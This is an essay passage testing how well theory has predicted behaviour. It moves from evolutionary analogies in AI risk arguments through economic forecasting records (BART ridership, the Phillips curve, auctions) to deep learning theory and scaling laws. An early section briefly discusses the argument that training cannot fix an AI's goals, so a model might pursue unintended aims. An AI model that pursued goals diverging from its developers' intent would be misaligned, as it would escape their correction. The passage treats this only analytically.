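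When the environment changes, a cue can stop indicating what it used to. In the early 1980s, entomologists in Western Australia found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown, shiny and dimpled like a female's back. For most of the species' history, approaching anything that looked like this had been an excellent way to reproduce. An optimality model fitted to those earlier conditions would have been accurate, but it would not have predicted the beetles' response to the bottles. The beetle is following a rule that has stopped working, rather than pursuing some other goal with skill and foresight. The worrying arguments about AI depend on something more like a human, who can plan around obstacles and use contraception to get what they want.

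Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution in their book, as Barnett and colleagues summarize it. They say it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and that it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will do once it has more power.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that this misdescribes how people come to like ice cream. In his account, evolution produced a brain that learns and circuits that reward sugar and fat, rather than a mind that was trained on the savanna and stayed the same in the modern world. When a modern person eats ice cream, those circuits respond and the brain learns to want more. The desire comes from training in the modern environment, and anyone who knew about the reward circuits could have predicted it. This implies that developers who do not want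 an AI to value something should avoid rewarding it for that thing.

Barnett and colleagues make a related objection. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains another network, where we should expect surprising results. They think learning in the brain is a better comparison for gradient descent, since it also changes the connections that control behaviour. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", and give the example of a person raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, who will predictably come to think so too.

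They are right that evolution had much coarser control, and this makes the human case poor evidence about how far an AI's goals will stray. Ancestral humans could not have wanted to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene, whereas a language model learns from its training text what its developers say they want. But finer control over a network's connections does not give developers the same control over its goals, because gradient descent cannot choose between goals that lead to the same performance in training, as Hubinger and his co-authors argued in 2019. Neither their argument nor Steinhardt's more hopeful view of how networks handle unfamiliar cases depends on AI training resembling evolution.

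Learning within a lifetime is also a less reassuring comparison than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Children absorb local morals easily partly because their brains evolved for living among other people, and a neural network has no such inheritance except what it picks up from human data. A moral upbringing also doesn't guarantee moral conduct. Medieval European merchants grew up with the Church's teaching that lending at interest was wrong, but many did it anyway and hid the interest in currency exchange contracts. Some later gave money to the Church to atone, so they had probably absorbed the belief. Their upbringing predicted their moral beliefs better than it predicted their conduct when they could make a profit.

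## The record of theory-driven forecasts in economics and social science

The merchants who hid interest in currency contracts did what an economist would expect of people facing a rule that costs them money. Economists, like people who theorize about advanced AI, start from agents that pursue goals and try to work out what those agents will do. They have often predicted which way people would respond to a change, but seldom by how much or when. That makes their record worth examining, even though Yudkowsky thought economics too narrow a field to say much about expected utility theory.

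### A famous forecast of train passengers

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would use BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Planners usually treated travel between two districts like gravity, growing with the districts' size and shrinking with travel time, which said little about a new kind of transport. McFadden instead assumed that each traveller picks the option they like best and that tastes vary. If Vᵢ is a weighted sum of an option's cost, travel time and other features, the share of people who choose it is

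P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + …]

His team estimated the weights from 771 workers who commuted before BART opened. A minute of walking, for example, deterred people as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus did. The team then added BART by calculating its V from the same weights.

In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that the official forecast was for BART to carry 15 per cent of work trips, while his own was 6.3 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. Henderson repeats these numbers in a biography of McFadden. The forecast's accuracy has made it one of the most admired in economics.

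The original test was less impressive. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, reports that the model predicted 12.3 per cent of commuters would use BART, but 6.8 per cent did. It predicted that 7.5 per cent would walk to a BART station, but only 0.6 per cent of the sample, or four people, did. Train then recalculated the results without those four people or the option of walking to BART. For everyone else, the model predicted that 6.3 per cent would use BART, and 6.2 per cent did. McFadden's published shares for cars, carpools and buses also match this second calculation.

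Train had a reason for dropping walking to BART from the forecast: in this kind of model, one can remove an option with unusual features and still predict how people choose among the rest. But nobody had identified walking to BART as the unusual option before the results came in, so the famous figure is partly an accommodation of known results. The full forecast was about 80 per cent too high. BART itself forecast 258,500 riders in 1975, 97 per cent more than the actual 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016). The sample contained only about 635 people, so chance alone could have moved the observed share by nearly two percentage points. McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how far people would walk and how many would take the bus.

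Later rail forecasts were often poor. In a 1989 review of ten federally funded American projects, described in Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, Don Pickrell found that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65 per cent on average. The government had been ranking proposals by expected ridership relative to cost, which gave cities a reason to make optimistic forecasts. Forecasters did better in Washington, where a large system already existed. In 1994 they predicted 802,000 daily commuting trips by public transport in 2010, and TPB News' *Comparing Transit Forecasts Made 20 Years Ago to Actual Ridership in 2010* (2013) puts the actual number at 781,000.

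### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

Milton Friedman's best-known success was predicting that the relationship between inflation and unemployment would break down. In the 1950s and 1960s, inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower, a pattern called the Phillips curve. In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented it as a menu of policy choices, though they warned that the curve might shift. In December 1967, Friedman told the American Economic Association that the trade-off was only temporary. Edmund Phelps had made a similar argument shortly before. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, quote Friedman's summary: "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not."

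A simple version of the argument is

π = πᵉ + a(u* − u)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation and u is unemployment. The "natural rate", u*, is the level to which unemployment returns once people's expectations are correct, and *a* measures how strongly inflation responds.

Suppose u* is 5 per cent, a is 1, and inflation has been 2 per cent long enough that everyone expects it to continue. The government infers from past data that it can hold unemployment at 3 per cent by accepting 4 per cent inflation, so it tries. Workers and employers come to expect 4 per cent and allow for it when they set wages and prices. Keeping unemployment at 3 per cent now takes 6 per cent inflation, and later 8. If the government then gives up, unemployment returns to 5 per cent but inflation stays at 8 until expectations fall. The old pattern held only while people expected inflation to stay at 2 per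 cent, and the policy changed that expectation.

Milton Friedman predicted that the inverse correlation between inflation and unemployment would break. In 1967 American prices rose by about 3 per cent and unemployment was below 4 per cent. In 1975 both inflation and unemployment were above 8 per cent. *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought* (Mankiw and Reis, 2018) calls the prediction one of the greatest successes of forecasting by a macroeconomist. It was also risky because the correlation had been very strong, as *Friedman 1968 at 50* (Cochrane, 2018) points out.

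Robert Lucas generalized the argument in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. Regularities in people's behaviour depend on what they want and what they expect under the current rules. If a government changes the rules to exploit a regularity, people may revise their expectations and act differently, so the old data no longer show what the policy will do. Thomas Sargent illustrated this with American football, in which a team has four attempts to advance ten yards and often kicks the ball away on the fourth. If the league allowed only three attempts, anyone who understood why teams kick would expect many kicks on the third, while a statistician extrapolating from old games would expect none.

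The Lucas critique is a strong argument for reasoning from people's aims when conditions change, but it shows only that a regularity can break. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas's paper and found hardly any evidence of regularities that had broken for the reason he gave.

Friedman's prediction also seemed to fail at first. Economists tested whether each extra point of expected inflation raised actual inflation by a full point, and found a smaller effect. But they had estimated expectations from a weighted average of past inflation, with weights adding up to one. That makes sense only if people expect a rise in inflation to last. Lucas and Sargent pointed out that inflation had tended to fall back after a rise, so sensible people would have expected less than the average implied. The tests could therefore find a smaller effect even if Friedman was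 completely right. An error in an auxiliary assumption had counted against a theory that most economists later accepted.

The 1970s were not a clean test either, because oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which pushed up both inflation and unemployment. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* notes that some people credit Friedman with forecasting the decade's rising inflation. But he said only what would happen if governments kept trying to hold unemployment too low, not that they would do so.

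Other parts of the same address have held up less well. Friedman recommended steady growth of the money supply, but Mankiw and Reis explain that the link between money and spending proved too unstable for this to work. Friedman also doubted that central banks could aim directly at prices. But between the end of 1998 and the end of 2016, prices in the euro area rose by 38 per cent, close to the 42 per cent that increases of exactly 2 per cent a year would have produced.

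Economists have had more trouble with the numbers in Friedman's theory. He thought the initial effects of a change in inflation would last about two to five years. *How Precise are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?* (Staiger, Stock and Watson, 1996) found that a typical 95 per cent confidence interval for the American natural rate in 1990 ran from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent. At 6.4 per cent unemployment, a central banker could not have known whether to expect inflation to rise or fall. The Congressional Research Service's *A Changing Natural Rate of Unemployment* notes that economists have been unable to predict when the natural rate will change, which leaves the theory open to the charge that its users explain away failures afterwards. In June 2022 the economist Lawrence Summers said that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5 per cent, or one year at 10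 per cent. A year later American inflation had fallen from 9 to 3 per cent, with unemployment still below 4 per cent.

### Markets that economists built

Economists have predicted better when they could set the rules. In Vernon Smith's market experiments, each buyer privately learns what a unit is worth to them, each seller privately learns what it costs, and they trade by calling out offers. The experimenter sets these values and costs, and so can calculate in advance the price at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will supply. Smith's Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), reports that three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough for trading to match the theory in a wide range of cases, even if nobody knows anyone else's values. Teachers have since run thousands of similar trading periods with students in several countries.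 Prices typically started about 15 per cent above the predicted level and converged to within 2 per cent of it.

Smith considers this a hollow victory, because standard theory assumed far more knowledge than his traders had and did not predict how little they needed. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the traders with computer programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains. A market can therefore behave as the theory predicts even if no one in it is optimizing, so Smith's experiments are weak evidence that traders maximize expected utility.

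Auction designers have also predicted how companies would respond to particular rules. In 2000 Britain auctioned five mobile phone licences. It had only four existing operators, so at least one newcomer was certain to win a licence, and nine took part. The auction raised £22.5 billion. The Netherlands then held a similar auction for five licences, but it already had five operators. Economists warned in the Dutch press that newcomers would see little chance of winning and stay away. They were right about the direction. Only one weak newcomer competed, and the auction raised less than €3 billion. The government had extrapolated from British revenue and expected almost €10 billion.

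Alvin Roth studied schemes that assign new doctors to hospitals. An assignment is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. In an unstable assignment, a doctor and hospital who prefer each other have a reason to make a private deal, so Roth expected unstable schemes to collapse. He developed this idea from American history and then checked it in Britain, where regions had tried different schemes. Both stable schemes survived, and four of the six unstable ones collapsed. The two unstable schemes that survived were in small markets, where social pressure may have discouraged private deals. Eight schemes are a small sample, but the theory identified in advance which feature should matter.

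### Exchange rates, recessions and social change

Forecasts of whole economies have a much worse record. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested leading theories of exchange rates against a "random walk", which forecasts that the rate will stay the same. They compared forecasts up to a year ahead for the dollar against the pound, the mark and the yen. None of the theories consistently beat the random walk.

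An economist could partly excuse this failure, because theory itself implies that exchange rates should be hard to predict. If traders could tell that the dollar was about to rise, they would buy it now and the rise would happen immediately. But the theories failed even though Meese and Rogoff gave them a large advantage, supplying the actual later values of money supplies, interest rates and the other quantities that the theories would otherwise have had to forecast.

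In 1972 Charles Nelson tested a large model of the economy that the Federal Reserve had helped to develop. On data not used to build it, the model predicted most quantities less accurately than simple formulas that extrapolated each quantity from its own past.

Economists are particularly bad at predicting recessions. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast in April of the year before each recession predicted only five of them. Forecasters also predict recessions that don't happen. In October 2022 a Bloomberg model estimated a 100 per cent chance of an American recession within a year, but the economy kept growing.

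Experts on politics have done little better. Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple rules that extrapolated recent trends were more accurate. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially in long-range forecasts in their own field. This is a reason for caution about reasoning from a single deep principle, although Tetlock's experts seldom derived their forecasts from a theory in any strict sense.

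The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, published a more direct test in 2023. Dozens of teams forecast month by month how political polarization, life satisfaction, racial bias and other aspects of American society would change over a year. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks or members of the public. Teams did better if they relied on past data and used simpler models. The contest began in spring 2020, and the pandemic may have made forecasting unusually hard.

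Forecasts of social outcomes can be poor for reasons other than bad theory. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used almost 13,000 pieces of information per family to predict outcomes for children at age 15 and their households. They could use any method, including machine learning. The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent for eviction and three other outcomes, which was only slightly better than a formula with four variables.

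People's choices in laboratory experiments are easier to predict, though a theory of their goals may not be the best way to predict them. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the model predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological theories did.

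### Why direction is easier than size

The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, partly because a guess between "up" and "down" is right about half the time, as Meehl complained of psychology. A theory can also determine the direction without determining the size. Suppose commuters drive only when the advantage of driving over taking the train is worth more to them than the extra cost, and a city adds a $9 toll. Drivers for whom the advantage exceeded the old cost by less than $9 switch to the train, and nobody who already preferred the train has a reason to start driving. So driving cannot increase, whatever people's tastes are. How much it falls depends on how many commuters were within $9 of switching, and the theory does not specify that number or how long people take to change their habits.

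New York introduced a $9 toll of this kind for the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. About 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered in the first year, close to what planners had forecast. They could forecast the size of the drop because they had detailed data on local travel and could learn from earlier charges in cities such as London and Stockholm.

Theory can sometimes predict more than the direction of an effect without predicting its size. From 1747 a British house with ten windows owed tax on all ten, while a house with nine owed nothing extra, and the rate rose again at 15 and 20 windows. Anyone who understood the tax could predict that owners would favour 9, 14 or 19 windows. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found sharp peaks at exactly those numbers in eighteenth-century tax records. These peaks are much stronger evidence than one of Yudkowsky's examples for expected utility theory,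 the observation that some people look for ways around a costly rule. That observation could hardly turn out false, because a single such person makes it true.

Even directional predictions can fail when a change in price also alters something else. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000, six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. One can reconcile this with the theory by including guilt among the deterrents to lateness, but few economists would have done so beforehand.

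### What the successful cases had in common

Neither clear incentives nor a simple, designed environment is enough to make forecasts accurate. Currency traders have unusually clear incentives, yet Meese and Rogoff's models still failed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people reject small ones, and proposers most often offer half. Smith notes that people in such two-person games often end up with more than theories assuming self-interest predict, because they try to cooperate and frequently succeed.

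Repetition seems to help most when the situation stays the same and people quickly see the results of their choices. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that paid dividends for 15 rounds. Everyone knew the average dividend and could work out the asset's value, yet prices often rose far above it and then crashed. When the same people returned for more sessions, the bubbles usually shrank and disappeared. Investors in real markets have years of practice and still produce bubbles, perhaps because new investors keep arriving and booms differ.

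Limiting the number of interacting causes may matter more. An auction designer knows who can bid and what they are bidding for, while someone forecasting a recession has to allow for banks, governments, oil prices and people's beliefs about one another. Market designers can also remove causes they don't understand, which an economic forecaster can't do. These explanations overlap, since designed environments usually have clear incentives and few causes too, and nobody has varied all four across a large set of forecasts. The cases fit the view that knowing agents' goals helps prediction most when the forecaster also knows their options and beliefs.

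### What survives of expected utility theory

Individual choices violate expected utility theory in predictable ways. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain money. Offered a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the 4,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. If u is utility and u(0) is zero, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), which favours the 3,000 in the second pair, but most people chose the 4,000. This pattern violates independence, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

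Smith concludes that the theory is useful for teaching and for modelling consistent choice but seems inadequate for predicting behaviour. He finds the results far more encouraging in markets, where people are not consciously maximizing anything. Even there, people's apparent caution about risk depends on the type of market in which researchers measure it, which fits poorly with a theory that treats caution as part of a person's preferences.

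Economists often answer that someone will exploit inconsistent people until they learn. Yudkowsky uses the same argument about circular trades. Some people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, so a trader can take money from them through a circle of trades. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu did this to volunteers, most of whom stopped making the mistake after losing money a few times. According to McFadden, such exploitation also happens outside the laboratory in very active markets such as finance, but it is not universal.

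McFadden thinks people mostly use rules to protect themselves from bad choices. For example, a traveller who knows that maps can mislead the eye adds up the printed distances before choosing a route. On his view, forecasts that assume self-interest are often approximately right because people learn to avoid choices that clearly hurt them, even if they cannot work out the best one. Thornley's agents also protect themselves with a rule instead of maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky predicts that a capable AI will make decisions by weighting outcomes and multiplying them by something like probabilities. Evidence that people avoid obvious losses cannot show that even humans decide this way, since simple protective rules would produce much of the same behaviour.

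## How well machine learning theory has predicted learning systems

Neural networks should be easier to predict than commuters or currency traders. Researchers choose the equations that govern training, can record every number inside a network, and can repeat an experiment with one detail changed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing about the learning process is hidden and that the difficulty comes from the complexity of these systems. But in the early 2010s, the available theory gave people reason to expect two problems that mostly did not appear.

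Training a neural network means adjusting numbers called parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. A model with more parameters than training examples can memorize the examples, including any mistakes in them, so people expected it to overfit and do badly on new data. They also expected training to get stuck. Gradient descent moves the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. For simple models the loss is shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent reaches the bottom. A neural network's loss is "non-convex", with many dips and ridges, so gradient descent might settle in a dip where the loss is still high.

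### Why large networks did not overfit

Classical learning theory limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A typical result has roughly the form

test error ≤ training error + √(C / n)

where n is the number of training examples and C measures how many different labellings of them this kind of model could fit. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues, including Ben Recht, tested real networks against this reasoning. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and gave each one a random label, so that there was nothing general to learn. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned every label. On new photographs it scored about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. When the researchers trained the same network in the same way on the correct labels, it got about 86 per cent of new photographs right.

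Since the network could fit any labels at all, C was at least as large as n, and the formula allowed an error of 100 per cent. The experiment did not refute any theorem, because no model's error can exceed 100 per cent. But people had drawn from such theorems the advice to keep models small, and that advice failed. Something other than limited capacity was making the network generalize, and the theory did not identify it.

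Mikhail Belkin and colleagues then described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the classical account implies. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. At the peak, essentially only one setting of the parameters fits all the examples, and the model's predictions have to swing wildly between them to fit their random errors. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. Physicists had derived a similar peak from theory for simple linear models around 1990, but few people who worked on neural networks noticed.

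Other theorists hoped to rescue the classical limits by considering only the networks that training reaches. They relied on uniform convergence, a guarantee that for nearly every training set, every network under consideration does about as well on new data as on that set. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that this approach can also fail. They trained a network to distinguish points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and it classified almost all new points correctly. Then they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified these points, even though they look like an ordinary random sample. Each trained network therefore has a plausible data set on which it fails. A guarantee that covers all such combinations must allow for an error of nearly 100 per cent, even though the network hardly ever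 makes a mistake on fresh data.

Much of the newer theory no longer provides such guarantees. According to Simon and colleagues, the aim is to predict average behavior accurately instead of bounding the worst case.

### Why training did not fail

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, says that geometry physicists had worked out for complex materials may play a key role in explaining why networks train so well. Training can get stuck at the bottom of a valley, where every direction leads up. Suppose that at a flat point each direction is equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the others. With two directions, the chance that both lead up is one in four. With 100, it is about one in 10³⁰, and large networks have billions of directions. Real directions are not independent, but valleys far above the lowest loss are still exponentially rare, and most flat points are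 "saddles" with some way down.

Theory also implied a limit on the size of each step. Take a loss of ½λw², where w is a single parameter and λ measures how sharply the loss curves. Gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with

(1 − ηλ) × w

If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. If λ is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and w moves farther from the minimum. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. Analyses of training usually assumed that a network's sharpness, its curvature in the most sharply curved direction, stays below this boundary.

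In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. Training does not diverge because a real loss is not exactly a parabola. As the jumps from side to side grow, they push the parameters towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again.

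Theorists can now closely predict the path of the parameters in such experiments, but they worked out the explanation after seeing the measurements. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The explanation is also most complete for training that uses all the data at each step, whereas developers of large models use a small random batch at each step.

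### Calculations that worked

Theory has done better where researchers found cases simple enough to solve. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, without the extra step that lets ordinary networks represent complicated functions. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of such networks exactly. Under suitable starting conditions, a two-layer network learns each pattern in the data independently of the others. If a pattern has strength s and the network has so far learned an amount u of it, then

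du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while u, the strength learned so far, is small, then speeds up, then slows again as u approaches s, the pattern's full strength. Starting from u = 0.001, the network half learns a pattern of strength 4 in 1.04 units of time but needs 3.45 for a pattern of strength 1. It therefore learns strong patterns first, in distinct stages. Given facts about living things, for example, it separates plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. The exact formula requires uncorrelated inputs and carefully chosen starting weights, but ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. The trend therefore applies more widely than the exact numbers, as with the sex ratios of wasps.

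In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler solved a different case, networks with infinitely wide layers. So many parameters contribute to the output that each needs to change only minutely for the output to change a lot. For such small changes, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the network's output for an input x, θ stands for the parameters, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f for how sensitive the output is to each parameter. Because these sensitivities stay fixed, training becomes a standard statistical problem. A function called the neural tangent kernel, which compares the sensitivities for any two inputs, determines what the network will learn. With this kernel and some statistics of the data, theorists can calculate the network's error on new examples before training it, and the calculations match experiments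 well.

The same approximation leaves out feature learning, which is much of what makes networks useful. A network's hidden layers normally learn to detect features, such as edges or ears in a photograph. If the parameters barely move, those layers respond to a photograph just as they did before training and learn no features. The kernel theory therefore often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

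Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that compares the two kinds of training. A network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. If the researchers multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and line up with those of the three target neurons. If they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move but the loss still falls, so someone who checked only whether the loss was falling could miss the difference.

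Theorists next looked for a way to keep feature learning in very wide networks, and this led to their clearest practical success. Developers have to choose a learning rate, and trying several on a large model is expensive. The best choice normally depends on width, because when every weight changes by the same amount, a wider layer adds up more of those changes. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote the learning rate as

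η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and calculated which exponents keep every layer learning features at a steady pace. Their rules for this are the maximal update parameterization. For hidden layers under Adam, a common training method, c is −1, so a network 32 times as wide needs 1/32 of the learning rate. The theory implies that developers can find η₀ on a small, cheap network and reuse it on a large one.

Yang, Hu and colleagues reported tests of this in 2022. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training it. They also transferred settings from a model with 13 million parameters to one with 350 million, which beat the published results of BERT-large, a language model from Google. All the tuning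 for that test took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

These tests resemble Le Verrier's first prediction more than most results in the field do, because the theorists derived a rule, named something to measure, and could have been wrong. But their derivation applies to networks of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths developers use.

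### Scaling laws

The most influential predictions about large models come from formulas that nobody derived, and they concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the usual measure of loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The measure, called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word, averaged over the text. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, that word contributes 1.39 to the average. Lower values are better.

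In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this loss falls along a smooth curve as models get more parameters, data or computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the loss added by limits on model size and data.

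DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so with similar compute DeepMind could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. DeepMind built it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

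This overturned the 2020 advice of Kaplan and his colleagues, who had concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice the data. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They thought the earlier team had gone wrong partly by using the same learning-rate schedule for short and long training runs, which understated how well the short runs could do. Later researchers gave more weight to other choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count, which matters most in small models. Both teams had fitted smooth curves to careful measurements, but extending those curves led to different recommendations.

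The 2022 formula also needed correcting. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reanalysed the DeepMind data with colleagues in 2024. They found that the formula's published values fitted the data poorly, and raised its constant from 1.69 to about 1.82.

With a theory that explained the exponents, researchers could have settled such questions without another round of fitting. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why loss follows a power law or can reliably calculate the exponents for realistic networks in advance. Ganguli notes that a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with more data emerged only recently.

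Fitted laws can still forecast well under stable conditions. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But such a law applies to a particular kind of data and training method. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small-scale experiments that combined model recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for most of the progress and better recipes for the rest, and a curve fitted to 2019 models would not include those improvements.

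### The break in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should adopt this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The figures cover 13 models, tested on OpenAI code kept out of their training. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and by 17 per cent a year afterwards.

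Extending the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated 2026. The scaling formula gives no reason to expect such a change either. If developers multiply model size and data by the same factors each year, the two penalties shrink by fixed percentages, so the loss should fall by a smaller amount each year. For it to fall faster, the inputs must grow faster or the methods must improve. The METR finding therefore does not refute scaling laws, which relate loss to size and data, not to dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which might separate the two explanations.

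On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, which is consistent with this explanation. If gw is right, the slow years were unusual, and OpenAI may just have been catching up.

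The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against this. Across 19 models with downloadable weights, losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. But the 19 did not include OpenAI's models, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

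Whichever explanation is right, the old trend depended on decisions that people inside one company could change, much like the economic regularities Lucas warned about. A forecaster needs to know what drives the inputs as well as how loss responds to them.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a real science, which they call learning mechanics. They cite five kinds of evidence: cases that theorists can solve exactly, simplified limits such as infinite width, simple laws found by measurement, rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and regularities that different networks share. One such regularity is that two image generators with different internal designs can turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures.

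They also set seven criteria for the theory they want. It should start from first principles, make mathematical statements, and predict the results of simple, repeatable experiments. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and "humble", meaning that it specifies where it stops applying. No existing result meets all seven criteria. The maximal update parameterization comes closest on prediction and usefulness. Scaling laws are useful but do not start from first principles.

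The paper acknowledges that developers found most of their training methods by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". It also notes that researchers have not yet found simple general laws for most of the large-scale quantities they can measure in a network.

That admission matters because the paper is a collection of successes, some of them by its own authors. Its 14 authors include Cohen, who described the edge of stability, and Jacot, who introduced the neural tangent kernel. They compare today's measured laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which physicists explained only later. The comparison is fair to some extent, but the Titius–Bode rule was also a simple numerical pattern, and no one ever found an explanation for it. Scaling laws have passed many more tests than that rule did, which is a better argument for them than their resemblance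 to Kepler's laws.

The programme does make some claims that evidence could refute. Many theorists assume that a practical network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or stated it precisely, but they say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that developers could not obtain in any other way.

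Another objection is that a network depends on its training data, whereas Newton could predict a planet's orbit from only masses, positions and velocities. Simon and colleagues concede that no one has yet found a simple way to describe data distributions, but they hope that shared patterns, such as the regular frequencies of words across languages, will make the problem manageable.

### From loss to abilities

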